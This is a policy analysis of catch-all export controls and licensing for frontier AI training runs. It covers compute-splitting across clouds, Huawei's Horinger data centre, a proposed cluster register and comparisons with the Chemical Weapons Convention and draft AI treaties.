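An official reviewing the export of a valve can compare it with what a missile needs. A training run is harder to assess because the model does not exist yet, and developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training. The same model could be used to tutor schoolchildren or, after a little more training, to write malicious software. Approving nearly every application would add little except delay, while refusing whatever officials can't assess would block a lot of useful work.

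Officials could avoid some of this by licensing a run in stages. A licence could require the developer to test the model at set points, protect it from theft and stay below an agreed number of operations. Officials would then judge test results rather than forecasts. Heim and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider could pause a run that goes beyond what the government has approved, and providers already have the technical means to cut off a customer. Staged licensing works less well when the developer owns the chips, because nobody else can pause the run.

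The number of applications might be manageable at first. Egan and Heim expect most customers to stay far below a frontier-scale threshold and a few to go far above it, with not many in between. Even so, BIS would need to hire or borrow specialists in testing AI models.

Officials could instead judge the developer, as they do when they add a company to the Entity List. That is much easier, but it turns the clause into an end-user control and lets through a dangerous model from a trusted company. Taken literally, this premise is probably false today. A more modest version, in which officials set conditions and check the results, seems achievable for a few dozen runs a year.

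### Enough punishment to deter

The enforcement record gives this premise little support, since most AI cases so far concern smuggled listed chips. The financial incentives also weaken it. For large sales, US law caps the civil penalty at twice the value of the transaction. If half the price of a chip is profit, a supplier that cares only about money would expect to lose on a sale only if it thought its chance of paying the maximum penalty was above one in four.

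Experience in banking is more encouraging. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators failed to enforce a reporting duty on banks from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied during that time. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Only a handful of companies make AI chips or rent them out in the tens of thousands, so a penalty for one could have a similar effect on the others.

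Supervising banks is expensive, though. The 2024 federal budget gave the US financial-crime agency $229 million, about what BIS received in 2026 for all its work. The Boston penalty also made customers more evasive.

Speed is another problem. A training run can finish in 100 days, while an investigation may take years, and a fine does not remove the trained model. For rented chips, it is therefore more useful to warn the provider while the run is still under way than to secure a conviction years later.

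### Four developers

The strongest case for a catch-all is the Malaysian data centre that imports 196,000 unlisted chips, each as fast as the H20, and rents them all to one Chinese developer. The manufacturer is within reach of US law, and the order is so large that the manufacturer could hardly avoid learning who the tenant is and roughly what the chips are for. Current rules lack a clause that names the use. With such a clause, the manufacturer would need a licence before delivery. If the tenant appeared only after delivery, the duty to get a licence would have to fall on the data centre instead.

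A training run spread over several clouds is harder to detect, because no provider sees all of it. A developer could rent 29,000 H100s from each of five providers in turn, for 20 days each, and move the partly trained model from one to the next. Each provider would count only 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of a 10²⁶ limit. Heim and colleagues propose that providers also measure computing speed, which would help here because each of the five would see a cluster fast enough for a frontier run.

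That does not help if the developer uses ten providers at once, with 2,900 chips at each. Each provider then sees a tenth of the operations at a tenth of the speed. Egan and Heim compare this with "structuring", in which bank customers split up cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

Providers could catch a customer that splits its computing among them by comparing customer lists, but competition law may restrict that. Egan and Heim note that US authorities have accepted the sharing of information about cyber threats, and that software can find the customers two companies have in common without revealing the others. A simpler option would be for every provider to report its large customers to a government office, which would add up each customer's use across providers. The office would need help from other governments if the providers were in different countries. Tan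 also warns that shell companies can hide a common owner.

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much computing power a country can build with its own chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to count the cooling units on the roofs. From the heat these units could remove, they estimated that four buildings, three of which appeared to be running, had 286 megawatts for computing. From Huawei's sales over time, they inferred that the site was operating about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

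The central estimate, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, is only about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the American site that Cottier and Bye rank as the world's largest. But at 40 percent of peak performance, that capacity would complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days. The run would take 81 days at the low end of the range and 21 at the high end. These figures assume that one developer uses the whole site and that Huawei's chips work together as well as Nvidia's, both of which are doubtful. At half the utilisation, the run would still take only 72 days on the central estimate.

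No supplier has to ask Washington's permission to install a chip at Horinger, and the BIS presumption against Ascend chips has little force inside China. A catch-all can apply only further up the supply chain, as section 744.23 does when it covers any item for a factory known to make advanced chips. Such controls can limit how many sites like Horinger China builds, but they can't reveal what a finished site is training. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from a factor of 73 in 2026 to a factor of 11 in 2028, so the upstream controls may lose some of their effect.

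When an American laboratory trains a model in the United States, its compute suppliers know a great deal about the work. According to Epoch AI's data on chip owners, OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Google and Amazon. These suppliers could easily tell an official that a frontier run was under way, but export law gives the official no power to stop it because nothing is exported.

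Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that US law let the government ask domestic companies for information but gave it no clear way to check the answers or make a provider halt a training run. A domestic licensing law could provide those powers. It would still be hard to apply to a company like Google, which owns its chips and trains its own models, because there is no separate supplier to question. For such companies, Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme.

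This last gap matters most to people worried about what the strongest models can do, rather than which country has them. A clause that covers only exports leaves out much of the world's frontier training.

| Developer | Is a supplier within reach of export law? | Can the supplier learn the use? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant of 196,000 unlisted chips in Malaysia | Yes | Yes, from the order or the rental contract | A clause has to name frontier training |
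| Developer using ten clouds | Usually | Not from its own records | Governments have to add up the rentals |
| Huawei's site at Horinger | Only makers of chip-making tools, memory and similar goods | They may know about the chip factory, but not the run | China has to accept limits or inspections |
| American laboratory at home | No, because nothing is exported | Yes | Congress has to pass a domestic law |

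### A combined clause

Governments could fill some of these gaps by combining a catch-all control with a duty to declare. The version below keeps the four parts of the pump clause and adds a register of clusters. Its numbers are illustrative.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Item | Any AI chip, server or rented computing power, listed or not |
| Use | Training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations, counting every stage and any training examples the developer generates |
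| Knowledge | The supplier knows of the use, is aware of a high probability of it, or has received an official notice |
| Questions | Before supplying more than 12 million TPP to one customer, the supplier obtains a signed statement of its owner, its purpose and its other computing power |
| Duty | A supplier with knowledge notifies the licensing office and waits up to 30 days for a decision on whether it needs a licence |
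| Register | Operators declare clusters above 12 million TPP before switching them on, and report every tenant above 1 million TPP |
| Later changes | A new tenant or purpose counts as a new supply |
| Licence conditions | The office can cap the number of operations, require tests and order a cloud provider to pause the run |

The limits of 10²⁵ operations and 12 million TPP are consistent with each other. A customer with just under 12 million TPP, or 758 H100s, would need about 13 months to reach 10²⁵ operations, so a supplier that stays below the TPP limit is unlikely to be supporting a covered run alone. The duty to notify follows the EU model, which suits this clause better than the American duty to apply for a licence straight away because the office would have the register and could see information unavailable to the supplier.

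The office could use the register to trigger licensing by sending official notices to suppliers. If a developer rented 750 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites, all ten suppliers would report it under the combined clause, and the office would find a total of about 119 million TPP under one ultimate owner. It could then ask the developer what it was training and, if the answer was unsatisfactory, notify all ten suppliers on the same day. Each supplier would then have the knowledge that triggers licensing, whatever it had known before. To stay out of the register, the developer would have to split the same chips into about 120 contracts of 63 chips each.

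Suppliers could also use the register, since an order for a site missing from it would be a warning sign. An operator that failed to declare a cluster would have broken the law whatever it was training, so prosecutors would not have to prove the cluster's purpose.

The low reporting line would put many ordinary companies and universities in the reports, because 63 H100s cost about $2 million in 2025. The paperwork would be light, since the information is already on the bill, but customers might object to a government having a list of who uses how much compute. Heim and colleagues would have providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. That protects privacy better, but it would miss the ten-site developer, whose individual contracts look ordinary. A government's choice between the two rules depends on how likely it thinks developers are to split their contracts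 this way.

The clause also relies on thresholds, which a catch-all is meant to avoid. Its thresholds would do less harm than those in a control list, because crossing most of them leads to a form or a question. The exception is the limit of 10²⁵ operations, which officials would have to revise regularly. The clause cannot reach Horinger as long as it remains part of one country's export law.

### Supplier states and treaty members

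Supplier states impose export clauses on countries of their choosing. The United States can require a licence for chips going to China without accepting any limit on its own laboratories. An agreement on frontier training would have to bind all its members equally, or the countries it restricted would have little reason to join. Export controls also invite retaliation. Tan recalls that when the United States extended its controls to the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies in 2025, China responded with sweeping limits on rare earths.

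Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have argued for decades about whether the two kinds of rule can coexist. Article XI protects peaceful trade in chemicals by barring members from maintaining restrictions among themselves that impede it and are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention". Members also promise to review their national trade rules to make them consistent with the treaty's purpose.

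Iran, Cuba and several other developing countries have long argued that the Australia Group's controls break this promise. They say a country that has given up chemical weapons and opened its factories to inspectors should be able to buy the same pumps and chemicals as any other member. A catch-all makes the grievance worse because it lets a supplier's government block goods that the treaty does not list, based on intelligence that the buyer never sees.

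The Australia Group's members defend their export controls by citing Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids every party to help anyone, in any way, to make chemical weapons. They say they cannot meet that obligation without checking where sensitive goods go, so their controls are compatible with the treaty and even necessary to carry it out. They add that they refuse very few sales.

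Both readings depend on the word "incompatible", which the treaty doesn't define. In 1992, while the treaty was being negotiated, the Australia Group's members said they would review their controls with the aim of lifting them for countries that fully complied. They have kept the controls, partly because some treaty members, such as Syria, turned out to be hiding weapons. In 2011 the treaty's members adopted a framework for carrying out Article XI, but it did not settle the argument. India, once among the critics, joined the group in 2018, and its membership eased its own position without changing the rule for other countries.

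The treaty's own trade restrictions cause less resentment because they separate members from non-members. Since 2000, for example, the treaty has barred members from sending Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside it. A country can escape that restriction by joining, but joining does not free it from a supplier group's suspicion.

Draft AI treaties have so far relied more on counting hardware than on knowledge triggers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would cover any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, regardless of who made them or whether a control list names them. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member would have to find all such clusters on its territory and move them into declared facilities. Other members would monitor the process through on-site inspections and inventory checks.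 A central technical body would coordinate this monitoring and could also tell a member to gather its chips into fewer places. When chips crossed a border, both countries would have to agree with that body on the route, custody and receipt.

If China joined, the draft would deal with Horinger in a way that no export clause can. It would treat an American laboratory the same way. Its threshold of sixteen H100s is also very low. Those chips have a total TPP of about 253,000, one forty-seventh of the BIS threshold for data centres. They could complete only about 5.5 × 10²² operations in 100 days at 40 percent of their peak, and DeepSeek's V3 run took about 60 times as many.

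A threshold this low makes splitting very difficult, but it would give inspectors a far longer list than the OPCW's. The draft correctly notes that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and that individuals rarely own so many, but thousands of companies and university departments do or soon will. It points to the 1991 START treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons. Those governments owned the weapons and already knew where they were, whereas most AI chips belong to private companies, and 120 days is a short time to find them all.

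Measuring compute in "H100-equivalents" covers unlisted chips but needs an agreed conversion. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* follows Epoch AI in dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. This method ignores memory and the links between chips, the two features Nvidia kept strong in the H20. Manufacturers would have an incentive to design for whichever features the formula left out, though they would gain little at a limit of 16 chips.

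A catch-all could still have a place in such an agreement if it applied to everyone. Members could promise, as in Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, not to help anyone carry out undeclared or forbidden training. Each would then pass a knowledge-triggered clause for its own suppliers, covering domestic sales as well as exports. American and Chinese laboratories would face the same rule. Suppliers would also know better what to look for, because any site missing from the register would be suspect.

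The drafters would need to say whether members could keep stricter export controls against one another, a question the chemical treaty left to interpretation. If the United States kept its chip controls in full, China would gain little by opening its data centres to inspectors. If the United States lifted them on the first day, it would lose its main leverage before anyone had checked China's declarations. Members could agree to lift the controls in steps, each after a fixed number of satisfactory inspections, but they would first need to agree on what inspectors can establish about a training run.
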